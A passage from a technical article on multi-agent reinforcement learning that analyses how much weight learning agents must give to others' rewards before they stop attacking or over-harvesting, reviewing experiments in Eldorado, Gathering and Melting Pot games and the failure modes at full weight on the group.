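and attacking pays at any λ below this. The ratio is 1 for a theft that destroys nothing. If the thief takes one unit and ruins two more, it is 1/3. The more wasteful the attack, the less concern for the victim it takes to deter the attacker.

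The formula assumes that a stolen unit is worth the same to both agents. Suppose instead that it is worth 4 to a starving attacker and 1 to a well-fed victim, and that the victim loses another 2 from the attack itself. The attacker gains 4 and the victim loses 3, so the pair is better off overall and even an agent with λ = 1 should attack. In a game where agents can steal food but can't give it away, stealing may be the only way to get food to the agent that needs it most.

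### Striking first

An agent may also attack because it expects to be attacked. This makes sense only if striking first can prevent the other agent's attack, for instance by stunning that agent or removing it from play.

Suppose two agents decide at the same moment whether to strike or hold back. A blow always lands on an agent that holds back. If both strike, each blow lands with probability *p*, because an early blow can stop the other. When both strike, each agent therefore gains *t* with probability *p* and loses *t* + *d* with probability *p*, for an average of −*pd*. Each agent's payoffs are as follows.

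| | Other holds back | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −(t + d) |
| Strike | t | −pd |

These payoffs give a greed threshold of t/(t+d), above which peace is stable. The fear threshold, below which war is stable, is

$$\frac{t+(1-p)d}{t+pd}$$

If blows prevent nothing, p is 1 and the thresholds are equal. The better a blow is at preventing another, the higher the fear threshold, while the greed threshold stays where it is. With t = 1 and d = 2:

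| Chance that each blow lands when both strike | Peace is stable above | War is stable below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

For any λ between the two values in a row, peace and war are both stable. At p = 0.5, an agent under attack can't reduce the total expected damage by striking, because one blow lands on average either way. Striking only shifts half of the risk to the other agent, but any agent with λ below 1 prefers that to bearing the whole risk itself.

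The outcome a pair of learners reaches then depends on their experience. At p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, an agent does better to strike if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to strike. Learners usually begin by acting at random, so they attack often if the game allows it. If its partner strikes half the time, an agent does better to strike at any λ below 0.6, even though peace would be stable from 1/3 upwards. So the threshold found by training agents can be well above the gain-to-harm ratio.

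### Scarcity and the tagging beam

In Gathering, agents collect apples and can remove a rival for a while by hitting it twice with a beam. The gain-to-harm ratio of an attack depends on how many apples there are. Suppose the rival would have picked ten apples during its absence. If apples are scarce, the attacker might pick nine of them itself, so the ratio is 0.9 and the group loses one apple. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the attacker gains nothing, so the ratio is 0 and the group loses all ten.

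Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of play. They trained pairs of selfish agents for 40 million steps and measured how often each agent fired while both were present. Agents became highly aggressive where apples were scarce or removals were long, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose. When apples grew back so fast that no agent could keep up, even the most patient agents didn't learn to attack.

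This fits the accounting above, but because the agents were selfish, their behavior shows only whether an attack benefits the attacker. The experiment can't show how much weight on the victim's payoff would have stopped them from attacking.

In Gathering, agents also have a reason to fight back. Two aggressive agents typically took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were therefore Prisoner's Dilemmas.

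The learning algorithm also affected how often agents fired. More patient agents fired more, probably because tagging a rival brings a reward only later, when the attacker has the apples to itself. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to aim at a moving rival. Agents that learned from a store of a million experiences fired less than those with a store of 100,000, because the extra experience helped them more with dodging than with aiming. Agents may therefore be peaceful because they can't fight well, and the weight at which fighting begins depends on the learner as well as the game.

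### The rules of Eldorado

Eldorado is the survival game from the first section. Ivanov and colleagues built it on Neural MMO, an environment for games with many agents.

Two agents move around a grid and can see the whole game: both agents' positions, health and supplies, the state of the food tiles, and what each agent did on the previous turn. Each agent uses one unit of food and one of water per turn, and a visit to a food or water tile provides 6 units. Water never runs out, but a food tile takes 6 turns to recharge, so it supplies at most about one unit a turn, enough for one agent. The agents therefore have to spread out across the food tiles or take turns at them.

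An agent has at most 10 points of health. Its health falls while it lacks food or water and recovers while both supplies are above 16. An agent that runs out of health receives a reward of −1, and one that survives for 1,000 steps receives +1. There are no other rewards. An agent that dies or finishes starts again immediately.

A blow takes one health point from the victim, or two points one time in fifty, and transfers one unit of food and one of water to the attacker. An agent can move in one of four directions or stay put, each with or without an attack, which makes ten possible actions. It can therefore attack without giving up its move, and an agent that acts at random attacks on half of its turns.

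Because the only rewards come at the end of a life, stealing food benefits an agent by lowering its risk of death. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death 300 steps away counts for 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. At the start of a life, the reward for surviving all 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004, so the agents are in effect trying not to die within the next few hundred steps.

### How BAROCCO combines two values

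Agents trained directly on the blended reward did worse in Eldorado than selfish ones, probably because of the race to die first. Ivanov and colleagues' method, BAROCCO, learns a selfish value and a social value separately and blends them only when an agent chooses an action.

In the Q-learning version, each agent has two neural networks. For each action, the selfish network estimates $Q_i$, the agent's own future return, and the social network estimates $Q_i^{SW}$, the action's contribution to the group's return. Training then repeats these steps:

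1. **Act.** Each agent takes the action with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\,Q_i + \lambda\,Q_i^{SW}$$

 It sometimes acts at random instead, always at first and less and less often as training goes on.

2. **Store the result.** The algorithm records what the agents observed, did and received, and later draws random batches of these records to learn from.

3. **Update the selfish network.** Its new target is the reward just received plus the discounted selfish value of the next action:

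$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(\text{next action})$$

For the next action, BAROCCO uses the one with the highest blended value, because that is the one the agent will take, whereas an ordinary Q-learner would use the one with the highest selfish value.

4. **Update the social networks.** The algorithm adds the two agents' selfish targets, $y_1 + y_2$, to get a target for the group. A further network, the *mixing network*, combines the two social values into one estimate of the group's return. The algorithm adjusts this network and both social networks to bring the estimate closer to the target.

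The mixing network comes from QMIX, an algorithm for training teams with a common goal. The group estimate must not go down when an agent's social value goes up. So if each agent picks the action with its highest social value, together they pick the combination with the highest group estimate. QMIX addresses credit assignment because each agent learns a separate value for its own actions.

Here is an invented example of a choice. An agent estimates its own return at −0.20 if it attacks and −0.22 if it doesn't. The other agent's return would be −0.30 after an attack and −0.22 otherwise. If the social network gives the true totals, they are −0.50 and −0.44. Attacking improves the selfish value by 0.02 and worsens the social value by 0.06, so the agent attacks if

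$$(1-\lambda)\times 0.02 > \lambda \times 0.06$$

that is, if λ is below 0.25. The gain-to-harm ratio gives the same answer, since the attacker gains 0.02 and the victim loses 0.08.

### Fighting at 0.3

In Eldorado, the two selfish Q-learners kept attacking each other and lived for a combined total of about 800 steps, split evenly between them. Agents with λ = 1 cooperated and survived. Plain QMIX did better than selfish Q-learning but slightly worse than BAROCCO.

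Ivanov and colleagues then lowered λ. At first this did little harm, and the agents still survived without attacking. At λ = 0.3, survival dropped sharply as the agents began to fight. The researchers trained agents only at separate values of λ, so the change occurred somewhere between 0.3 and the next higher value they tried.

It is unclear how much the fighting shortened the agents' lives. Ivanov and colleagues call 800 steps the selfish agents' "average lifetime", but in their graphs they label the same measure as the sum of both agents' episode lengths. Selfish agents lived for 800 of a possible 1,000 steps if the figure is an average, but only about 400 each if it is a sum. Either way, the agents can't have been hitting each other on most turns, because the thefts would cancel out and each agent would lose about one health point a turn, which would kill it in roughly ten turns.

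The paper graphs survival and inequality but doesn't give a rate of attacks, and a sudden drop in survival doesn't necessarily mean that fighting began suddenly. Because well-fed agents heal, attacks might gradually become more common as λ falls without killing anyone, until the damage outpaces the healing and survival collapses.

Each experiment also had only three runs. If agents at some λ ended up fighting in half of all training runs, all three runs would still end in peace one time in eight. This would matter most where peace and war are both stable, because the outcome there depends on chance events early in training.

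The result hasn't had much outside scrutiny either. The version Ivanov and colleagues published at a 2021 conference is a three-page abstract covering only their Harvest experiments. In it, they recommend that developers tune λ for each environment.

### What the agreement with theory amounts to

Ivanov and colleagues write that the *existence* of the threshold is consistent with their own one-shot game and with the analysis by Durugkar and colleagues. The experiment could hardly have contradicted this, because agents that fight at λ = 0 and live in peace at λ = 1 must change their behaviour somewhere in between. Almost any theory in which concern for others discourages harm would predict such a change.

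Predicting the threshold's *value* would be a much better test, but it requires the gain and the harm from an attack, which Ivanov and colleagues didn't measure. The rules alone don't determine them. Suppose a unit of food, a unit of water and a health point are all worth the same. A blow then transfers 2 units of value and destroys 1.02 on average, so the ratio of gain to harm is 0.66. To bring the ratio down to 0.3, a health point would have to be worth about 4.6 units of food or water. That may be true, but there is no independent reason to choose that figure.

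The exchange rate must also vary during a game, because food and health both matter more to an agent that is close to death. Each situation has its own gain-to-harm ratio, so under the simple theory, attacks should spread from desperate situations to ordinary ones as λ falls. If all fighting began at one weight, explaining it would require another factor, such as fear of the other agent's attacks.

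In the one-shot game with the Sacrifice action, learners stopped defecting between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4. The similarity to Eldorado is probably a coincidence, because the game's payoffs were chosen for illustration and have no connection with food, water and health there.

### Why 0.3 may not be the λ of the formula

Another, more technical reason not to compare 0.3 with a calculated ratio is that the individual social values have no fixed scale, because QMIX compares only the group estimate with a target. If both agents' social values halve and the mixing network doubles its inputs to compensate, the group estimate stays the same, so training doesn't favour either version.

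This is harmless in a team with a common goal, because each agent only needs to know which action has the highest social value, and halving all the values doesn't change their order. BAROCCO, however, adds the social value to a selfish value that has a fixed scale. Rescaling the social values therefore changes the λ below which the agent attacks, even though the agent, the game and the consequences of attacking stay the same. In the example above, if the social values are half their true size, at −0.25 and −0.22, the agent attacks at any λ below 0.4. If they are twice their true size, it attacks only below about 0.14.

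Let *k* be the size of the differences between social values, relative to the true differences in the group's return. The weight that the agent effectively puts on the other's payoff is then

$$\frac{\lambda k}{(1-\lambda)+\lambda k}$$

For a setting of λ = 0.3, this gives:

| k | Effective weight on the other agent |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.68 |

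The scale may change within a game. QMIX sets the mixing network's weights from the current state, so *k* can be different when the agents are starving and when they are well fed. It can also differ between training runs that use the same λ.

Ivanov and colleagues describe their rule as essentially the blended value, except that its social part reflects each agent's own contribution. Blending true values is equivalent to blending rewards, but this equivalence doesn't hold for contributions that QMIX can rescale. This hardly matters to a developer who tunes λ until the agents behave well, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret 0.3 as the rate at which one agent will trade its own survival against another's.

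### Measurements that would settle the question

An experimenter could measure the gain-to-harm ratio directly. Eldorado makes this easy because every attack has a matching action with the same movement and no attack. The experimenter would start from a saved situation in which one agent can hit the other, then run the game forward many times with the attack and many times without it, letting the trained agents make all later choices. The attacker's average gain in discounted return from attacking is *g*, and the victim's average loss is *ℓ*. Repeating this for many situations would show how often attacking is worthwhile at each λ, and the experimenter could compare that with how often agents actually attack.

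What the ratio shows depends on which agents are used in these runs. If the agents are peaceful, it shows whether one would gain by attacking first, and so whether peace is stable. If they already fight, it shows whether one of them would do better to stop.

To put λ on a known scale, the experimenter could replace the mixing network with a network that estimates the other agent's return directly. Each agent would then choose the action that maximizes its own estimated return plus λ times the other's. The actor-critic version of BAROCCO already avoids the problem in a similar way, because its social network estimates the group's return without a mixing network.

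A simpler test is to change how much damage a blow does. An attack improves the attacker's selfish value by t and lowers the group's return by d. With a social value of scale *k*, the agent is indifferent when (1−λ)t = λkd, or

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{t}{kd}$$

Doubling the damage should halve the threshold value of λ/(1−λ) for any fixed *k*, so a threshold of λ = 0.3 would fall to about 0.18. If blows did no damage and only transferred supplies between equally needy agents, fighting should continue at every λ below 1. A threshold that stayed near 0.3 in both cases would be strong evidence against the simple accounting.

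Finally, the experimenter could approach the threshold from both sides, lowering λ for agents that have learned to live in peace and raising it for agents that have learned to fight. If the peaceful agents started fighting at a much lower λ than the fighting agents needed to stop, there would be no single threshold at which agents begin to fight.

### More recent experiments

In the undergraduate honours project *Shaping Emergent Competitive and Cooperative Behaviors in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, Erickson (2026) trained teams of agents that could mine asteroids or fight each other. Increasing either the penalty for dying or the reward for mining reduced fighting and left more agents alive at the end. The effect of the mining reward resembles the one in Gathering, where agents with plenty to collect had less reason to attack. Neither change stopped the fighting completely, which Erickson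 attributes to the agents' pursuit of short-term rewards. The project changed the game's rewards but didn't vary how much weight agents gave to other agents' payoffs.

*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) places agents in a social network and adds the rewards of certain neighbours, multiplied by a weight, to each agent's own reward. These neighbours may be everyone the agent is linked to, only those with whom it forms a closed triangle, or only those on the shortest path to the best-connected agent. In Harvest, these preferences led to distinct differences in how often individual agents fired at others. The paper compares kinds of relationship and doesn't trace what happens as a single common weight falls.

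An attack in their version of Harvest takes far more from the target than it gives the attacker. An agent loses 1 point when it fires, and the target loses 50 if it is hit. Suppose a hit also lets the attacker pick six apples that the target would otherwise have picked. The attacker then gains 5 points and the target loses 56. The attack stops being worthwhile once the attacker gives the target's reward a weight above 5/56, or about 0.09, so a weight of 0.1 on a neighbour should be enough to protect it. An agent to whom the attacker gives no weight has no such protection. Gao and Ventresca's measure of aggressiveness counts how often an agent fires but not at whom, so it is hard to tell from this measure whether agents spare the neighbours they care about.

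## Measuring the threshold by training agents at many weights

In a one-shot game, the threshold can be calculated from the payoff table. Harvest and Eldorado have no payoff table, because the effect of picking an apple or attacking depends on what all the agents do afterwards. To find the threshold, researchers have to train agents at many values of λ and see where the group begins to do well.

Cooperation also comes in degrees in these games, so it isn't obvious what counts as doing well. In their work on Markov games, Willis and colleagues describe a public goods game where the first part of each contribution brings a higher return than the rest. Suppose seven players have 1 point each, and the organiser triples the first half-point that a player contributes and doubles the second, then divides the pot equally. Selfish players contribute nothing and keep 7 points between them. Above λ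 = 0.22 they contribute half and end up with 14, and above λ = 0.42 they contribute everything and end up with 17.5. The players therefore get two-thirds of the possible benefit at the lower of the two thresholds.

Willis and colleagues look for the weight that brings full cooperation. They count agents as fully cooperative if the group earns as much as it does when every agent learns from the total reward. The self-interest level s* is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still earns that much.

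### The procedure

Willis and colleagues apply their method to games from Melting Pot, a suite of test environments for groups of learning agents. It has these steps:

1. **Train one agent alone.** It learns to move around and collect food with nobody else present.
2. **Add agents one at a time.** Each agent learns only from its own reward, and training continues at every group size until the game is full.
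3. **Introduce reward exchange.** The same agents keep training while the share s that they keep falls in stages. The stages correspond to λ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.33, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 1.
4. **Record the group's total reward** at the end of each stage, over five independent runs.
5. **Compare the stages.** Find the share with the highest average total, then take the largest share whose average is not statistically worse.

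Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, or 18 million steps in total. Every agent has its own neural network, trained with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method.

The comparison in step 5 uses Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference and adjusts for the number of comparisons. For each share, it gives a p-value, the probability of a shortfall at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Willis and colleagues count a share as worse if its p-value is below 0.1. A share therefore passes if the test doesn't find it worse, which is weaker than evidence that it is just as good. With only five runs, the test could miss a real but modest shortfall, which would make the estimated threshold for λ too low.

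Starting from selfish agents makes the test harder, because in a game with both a cooperative and a selfish equilibrium, agents that already behave selfishly can easily stay that way. If they still become cooperative in every run, the selfish outcome is probably no longer stable. Willis and colleagues take this as evidence that cooperation is dominant, so their estimate is closer to the dominance threshold than to the equilibrium threshold.

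Because λ and training time rise together in this design, some of the improvement could come from the extra practice. By the end of the stage at λ = 0.2, the agents have trained for 54 million steps since reward exchange began. By the end of the stage at λ = 0.4, they have trained for 90 million.

### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

Commons Harvest is the Melting Pot version of Harvest, with seven agents and six patches of apples. Selfish groups of two to four agents did well in all five runs, but selfish groups of five to seven stripped the patches early and then had nothing left to pick. Willis and colleagues explain that each agent bears a smaller share of the loss from slower regrowth as the group grows.

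Clean Up is the Melting Pot version of Cleanup, with seven agents and a river to keep clean. The table gives the average group reward in both games around the threshold, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Share kept, s | λ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 (231) | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
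| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubles between λ = 0.33 and λ = 0.40, then levels off. The average at λ = 0.33 is clearly worse than the best average (p = 0.01). Willis and colleagues therefore place s* between 0.29 and 0.33, which puts the threshold for λ between 0.33 and 0.40.

At λ = 0.20 the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the five runs must have ended very differently. For example, one run near 620 and four near 105 would give these figures. The average probably rises with λ because more runs recover, rather than because the agents in every run become slightly more restrained. By λ = 0.40, all five runs had recovered.

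Even then, the seven agents together collected less than a single agent had alone. Willis and colleagues note that under full sharing, everyone would be better off if one agent harvested and the other six waited in an empty corner. So the threshold marks where these learners do as well as they can, which is still some way short of the best possible outcome.

Clean Up shows no comparable jump. Agents earn 79 per cent of the best average at λ = 0.33 and 90 per cent at 0.40. Willis and colleagues place s* between 0.25 and 0.29, so the threshold for λ is between 0.40 and 0.50. But the apparent difference from Commons Harvest depends on the p-value cut-off. The p-value at λ = 0.40 is 0.06, so with the more common cut-off of 0.05, that weight would have passed and the threshold would fall in the same range for both games.

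In recordings of one Clean Up run before training with reward exchange, three of the agents cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped all growth. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time and picked no apples. At λ = 0.5, cleaning is the better choice if the others gain more than two apples for each one the cleaner could have picked.

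### Schelling diagrams

A threshold means little unless the game is a social dilemma. To check that it was, Willis and colleagues chose one cooperative and one selfish policy from their trained agents. They ran the game with every possible mix of the two, from no cooperators to all cooperators, and averaged the rewards over 225 episodes. They plotted the results as a *Schelling diagram*. One line shows an agent's reward for cooperating and another shows its reward for defecting, depending on how many of the other agents cooperate.

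The agent gains by defecting wherever the defectors' line is higher. The gap between the lines measures greed at the right-hand end, where all the others cooperate, and fear at the left-hand end, where none of them do. With two players, the four end points are the T, R, P and S of the payoff table.

In Commons Harvest, defectors earn more than cooperators however many others cooperate, but the group's total rises with each cooperator, and all agents do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Defectors typically take the last apple in a patch, while cooperators show more restraint. Clean Up is also a dilemma, and the group's total jumps when a second agent cooperates because one cleaner can't reduce the pollution alone. Selfish agents also do some cleaning, but they usually wait until the river is dirtier.

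A Schelling diagram can also give a predicted threshold, although Willis and colleagues don't calculate one. Suppose that by defecting, an agent earns *g* more and lowers the group's total by Δ. The others must have lost g + Δ between them, so the gain-to-harm ratio is

$$\frac{g}{g+\Delta}$$

For example, if the agent gains 20 apples and the total falls by 30, the threshold is 20/50 = 0.4. Repeating the calculation for each number of cooperators would show whether the required weight changes as more agents cooperate. The prediction would cover only the two chosen policies, and an agent might still gain by adopting a policy between them.

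The diagrams are also used outside Melting Pot. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) includes them for Cleanup, for a coin-collecting game, and for long versions of the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift Game (another name for Chicken).

### A game that was not a dilemma

In the third Melting Pot game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 points divided among the four agents that didn't eat it. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Going by these rewards alone, the game looks like a dilemma, because a selfish agent should eat red mushrooms and switch to blue ones only once λ exceeds 1/3.

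Reward exchange did not help in this game, and the group's total fell slightly as agents shared more. This is because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. When an agent eats green mushrooms, the others eat the new green ones, and the first agent gets part of the reward. Green mushrooms are therefore the better choice even for an agent that cares only about itself.

The selfish agents had discovered this because they started in small groups. An agent on its own gets the full 2 points from a green mushroom, twice what a red one gives, so it learns early to eat green ones. Agents that Willis and colleagues trained in the full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little, although each would have gained by switching. The benefit comes many steps later, through what other agents eat, and the learning algorithm failed to connect it with its cause.

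The Schelling diagram confirmed that the game is not a dilemma by Willis and colleagues' definition, because the group's total reward was highest with one defector. A researcher who had trained agents only in the full group could easily have blamed their low rewards on a conflict of interest, when the real cause was a failure to learn.

### Agents without a selfish history

Willis and colleagues then repeated the training for Commons Harvest and Clean Up, this time starting with agents that had learned to play alone and had never had competitors. They placed these agents directly into the full group and kept the share s fixed throughout.

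Agents that kept their whole reward failed to cooperate. Agents that shared fully cooperated, as did agents at the estimated self-interest level. Agents that kept slightly more than that level also cooperated, but took longer. So agents with no selfish history could cooperate at a lower λ than agents that had to abandon selfish habits.

A range of weights with two equilibria would produce this result. The figures for group size suggest that the range in Commons Harvest could be wide. Suppose that picking an apple too early costs the group *D* later apples, and that all *n* agents would have shared those equally. A selfish agent then gains 1 − D/n by picking it, so it holds back only if *D* is larger than *n*. Groups of four selfish agents held back and groups of five did not, which puts *D* between 4 and 5. For seven agents, the gain-to-harm ratio is

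$$\frac{1-D/7}{6D/7} = \frac{7-D}{6D}$$

which is between 0.07 and 0.13. That is far below the measured 0.33 to 0.40.

The calculation assumes that an apple left on the tree will stay there and help the patch regrow. In a group that strips every patch, another agent will probably pick it within seconds, so restraint achieves little. Agents that start from such a collapse should therefore need a much higher weight. The estimate is very rough, since *D* must vary with the state of the patch, and seven agents may also find learning harder than four would. A run at λ = 0.1 with agents that have no selfish history would test the estimate, but Willis and colleagues tried no weight between zero and the one just below their estimated threshold.

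The gap could also come from habit. A policy-gradient learner usually makes fewer random moves as training goes on, so an agent that has settled on greedy harvesting may rarely try anything else, even when restraint would now bring more reward. Training longer at a fixed λ could help separate the explanations. If the selfish agents eventually recovered, slow learning would be the more likely cause.

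In both games, the group earned the most when agents trained at the self-interest level, and less when they shared their rewards fully. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily when more of their reward depends on their own actions.

### A steady rise in Harvest

Ivanov and colleagues also varied λ in Harvest, with five agents and both versions of BAROCCO. Selfish agents trained with the actor-critic version picked every apple they found and collected about 200 per episode. At λ = 1, the agents let the apples regrow and collected more than 800. Between these extremes, the total rose with λ, and Ivanov and colleagues report no threshold. The Q-learning version gave similar results. At λ = 0.9, its agents learned more slowly than at λ = 1 and ended with a slightly lower total, but they divided the apples much more evenly.

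A total that always rises with λ can still contain a jump. In Commons Harvest, the average also rose at each weight in the table up to 0.40, but most of the increase came in a single step. The results clearly differ at high weights. The total in Commons Harvest levelled off at λ = 0.40, while the agents in Harvest were still improving between 0.9 and 1.

The scale of λ could account for part of this. In the Q-learning version of BAROCCO, the social values have no fixed scale. If the differences between them were a tenth of their true size, setting λ to 0.9 would give the other agents an effective weight of only 0.47. But the actor-critic version has no mixing network and shows the same steady rise, so scale can't be the full explanation.

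Learning speed may matter more. If agents learn more slowly at lower weights, their total will be lower when training stops, even if they would have caught up later. This affected the agents in Commons Harvest less, because they kept what they had learned from one stage to the next.

Another difference is that Ivanov and colleagues trained new agents for each λ, so at weights with two equilibria, some runs might reach cooperation and others might not. If the proportion of runs that reach cooperation grows with λ, the average rises smoothly even though each run either cooperates or doesn't. An average of only three runs per setting can't distinguish this from a gradual change in every run, but a plot of the individual runs might.

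Finally, over-picking is a matter of degree. In the simple commons game, two players at equilibrium take gradually less as λ rises. The same could be true of agents in Harvest, at least until a patch is close to running out.

### Newer sweeps

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared online in 2026 but dates from a 2022 conference, varies the weight for pairs of agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent puts a weight α on its own return and 1−α on its partner's, and also prefers the two returns to be equal. When the returns are equal, the range tested in Cleanup, from α = 0.9 to 0.1, corresponds to λ from 0.11 to 9. Below α = 0.5, agents put more weight on their partner's return than on their own. In Cleanup, with ten runs per setting, agents cleaned more as α fell.

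The Harvest results show that the length of training matters. At high values of α, the pair's reward rose to a peak and then dropped, presumably because the agents first learned to find apples and later became fast enough to exhaust them. The drop shrank as α decreased and eventually disappeared. Stopping training at the peak would have hidden both the collapse and the threshold. The map also matters, because two selfish agents were enough to exhaust the apples here, while groups of up to four did well in Commons Harvest.

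*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studies the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its agents plan instead of learning a policy by trial and error. Each agent predicts its partner's next move, calculates the expected payoffs for both players, and usually picks the better action. The weights on its own payoff and its partner's sum to 1, so a weight of 0.4 on the partner's payoff corresponds to λ = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67.

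When both agents had the same weight, they cooperated with each other in half of the rounds at about λ = 0.67 and in more than 80 per cent by λ = 1. These averages come from 100-round games with 20 random seeds. The agents played the game with stronger greed discussed earlier, whose greed threshold is exactly 2/3. In theory the switch to cooperation is sudden, but the agents' random choices spread it over a range of weights.

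The boundary moved when Albarracin and colleagues fixed one agent at a high weight and raised only the other's. Mutual cooperation then reached 49 per cent at λ = 0.25, the game's fear threshold, and 72 per cent at λ = 0.33. This may be because agents in this sweep predicted their partner's moves as though the partner were selfish, so they expected it to defect. An agent that expects defection needs only enough weight to overcome fear, and at exactly that weight it should cooperate about half the time. However, the results were much the same when agents also learned about their partner from experience, so this explanation may be incomplete.

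### The measured thresholds on one scale

| Game | Agents | λ at which cooperation set in |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot dilemma with Sacrifice | 2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Eldorado | 2 | above 0.3, on BAROCCO's own scale |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, equal weights | 2 | about 0.67 |

A designer can move the threshold almost anywhere between 0 and 1 by changing a game's payoffs, so although most of these values are close together, they aren't evidence of a general constant of around 0.4.

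The experiments also measured different things. The Eldorado figure is the weight at or below which newly trained agents fought and survival fell sharply. The figures for Commons Harvest and Clean Up are the weights at which selfish agents had recovered enough that they were statistically indistinguishable from the best group. The scale of Eldorado's λ is also unknown, so its position in the table is uncertain.

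The published numbers measure different things, though they are even closer before conversion. Commons Harvest has a self-interest level of at least 0.29, which is the share of its reward that an agent keeps. Agents in Eldorado fight at 0.3, which is a weight on the group. Converting a share to λ depends on the number of agents, and with the seven in Commons Harvest, 0.29 becomes λ = 0.4.

Changing one rule of a game and measuring the threshold again would be more informative than comparing different games. Willis and colleagues propose two such changes for future work: making resources scarcer and giving agents a way to punish each other.

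## When the weight on the group is too high

All the thresholds so far are minimums. Even if agents cooperate once λ passes 0.4, setting it to 1 can reduce what the group earns. In both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, groups earned more at the self-interest level than when they shared their rewards fully, and other experiments have found larger losses at full weight.

### Agents that give up everything

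An agent gives up *c* of its own reward when the others gain *b* in total and λ*b* is greater than *c*. At λ = 1, it does this whenever the others gain more than it loses. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely because letting the others pass lowers the average travel time. The column player in their one-shot game similarly gave up 10 points to raise the total by one.

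Ivanov and colleagues saw a related failure in Eldorado when they trained *actor-critic* agents, in which one network chooses the actions and others estimate how good they are. The agents that began to fight at λ = 0.3 were Q-learners. Selfish actor-critic agents learned to coordinate their movements but kept attacking each other. At λ = 1, the pair lived longer in total, but one agent collected all the resources and accounted for most of that time. At lower weights both agents survived, and the best results came at λ = 0.5.

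Unlike the Sacrifice action, this arrangement doesn't produce the highest total reward. Two surviving agents are better for the group than one, so an agent rewarded only for the sum should keep both alive. Ivanov and colleagues call the outcome a *local optimum*, meaning that small changes make it worse even though a much better arrangement exists.

Agents can get stuck there when one learns to feed itself first, because a food tile feeds only about one agent. The other agent can help immediately by keeping out of the way, while learning to find food would take some of the first agent's supply before it did any good. At λ = 0.5, an agent values its own survival twice as much as its partner's, so the second agent has more reason to keep trying to find food.

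The Q-learners avoided this trap even at λ = 1. With only three runs per setting, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the algorithm.

Changing the measure of welfare also solved the problem. Actor-critic agents that maximised the lower of the two long-run returns survived for nearly the maximum time, even with no selfish component in their decisions. Extra food for the better-off agent doesn't raise the lower return, so letting one agent take everything did not improve this measure.

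### Efficiency against fairness

In Harvest, full weight on the group gave the highest total payoff, but the agents' shares were uneven. Ivanov and colleagues measure fairness as 1 minus the *Gini index*, which is the average gap between two agents' payoffs divided by twice the mean payoff. The average includes each agent's gap of zero with itself. For five agents, the measure is 1 if all collect the same amount and 0.2 if one collects everything.

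An agent with λ = 1 is indifferent between picking an apple and leaving it for someone else, so its reward doesn't favour an even division. At λ = 0.9, an apple is worth 1 to the agent that picks it and 0.9 to each of the others. This small difference may explain why the Q-learners at 0.9 divided the apples much more evenly than those at 1, though their total was slightly lower.

Maximising the minimum again worked as an alternative to maximising the sum. Actor-critic agents that maximised the minimum collected slightly fewer apples but shared them far more evenly. For this to work, the algorithms had to combine long-run returns. When they used the lowest reward at each step instead, the total fell sharply. With five agents, at least one usually picks nothing on a given step, so the minimum is almost always zero or less and gives the agents very little to learn from.

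### The race to die first

Agents that learned directly from the summed rewards at each step did worse in Eldorado than selfish agents. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to agents racing to die first to avoid the penalty for their partner's death. If the only reward is −1 on dying, and one agent dies at step $T_1$ and the other at a later step $T_2$, their returns at λ = 1 are $-\gamma^{T_1}$ and $-(\gamma^{T_1}+\gamma^{T_2})$. The agent that dies first therefore has the better return, however long the other survives.

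The incentive to die first is stronger at higher weights. An agent that is alive when its partner dies receives a penalty of λ, which it could avoid by dying one step earlier. It then has to weigh this penalty against the benefit of postponing its own death. If it would outlive its partner by *d* steps, dying first is better when

$$\gamma^{d} > \frac{1}{\gamma} - \lambda$$

With γ = 0.99, this gives:

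| λ | Dying first is better unless the agent would outlive its partner by more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | (never better) |
| 0.1 | 9 steps |
| 0.5 | 67 steps |
| 0.9 | 220 steps |
| 1 | 457 steps |

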